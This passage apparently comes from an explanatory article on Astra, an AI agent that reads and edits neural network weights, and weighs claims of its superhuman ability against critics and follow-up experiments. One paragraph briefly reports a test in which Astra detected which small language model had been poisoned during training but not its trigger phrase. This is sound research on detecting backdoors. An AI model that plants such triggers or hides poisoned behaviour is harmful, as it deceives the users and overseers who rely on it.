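Further training helped here, unlike in Lehmann's games. One likely reason is that the language model can learn when to use a module and when to ignore a broken one, so training can help without improving the written program. The scores probably overstate the general benefit, because the agent chose modules by looking at failures on these kinds of tasks. However, most of the modules also worked on the larger Qwen3-1.7B after adjustments to their connections.

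### Could a skilled person do the same?

Takehi and colleagues describe Astra's ability as "well past what we'd expect from humans or conventional algorithms". The software engineer Sean Goedecke disagrees in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (2026), where he argues that a good machine learning researcher could do every task in the MIT post. Each input of the game networks has a label, such as "agent" or "moving objects", and belongs to a known cell of the grid. Three lines of Python turn the first layer into a heatmap, on which Breakout's paddle appears as a row along the bottom.

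Experiments by Goworek and colleagues mostly support this account of how Astra reads weights. They trained networks on three new games, and Astra recovered the layout of each but usually missed the rules. In a version of Whac-A-Mole, for example, it found all nine holes but wrongly described the player as catching moles by stepping on them. In all ten runs of another test, Astra identified which of two small language models the researchers had poisoned during training, but it never found the phrase that triggers the bad behaviour.

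Astra's edit to Qwen3.5-0.8B raised the model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 7.9% to 48.1%. The model's main problem had been getting stuck in loops, and the edit stopped the loops without making it better at mathematics. Honnibal also objects that the post's summary makes it sound as if Astra read the raw weights, when it wrote Python programs and ran the model. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) found that the best agents could write working control networks but couldn't yet reliably patch language models.

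People have set weights by hand for adders, parity and whole computers, so a skilled person could very likely write a Breakout player too. The stronger argument for the language models is that they need less effort. Astra wrote its player in one reply, without running any code, and Papailiopoulos says that attaching hand-set circuits to a language model was too painful to attempt in 2023. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, credits the MIT team with releasing complete logs, which let others check what Astra did. None of these experiments gave people the same tasks, so the claim that Astra exceeds human ability remains untested.
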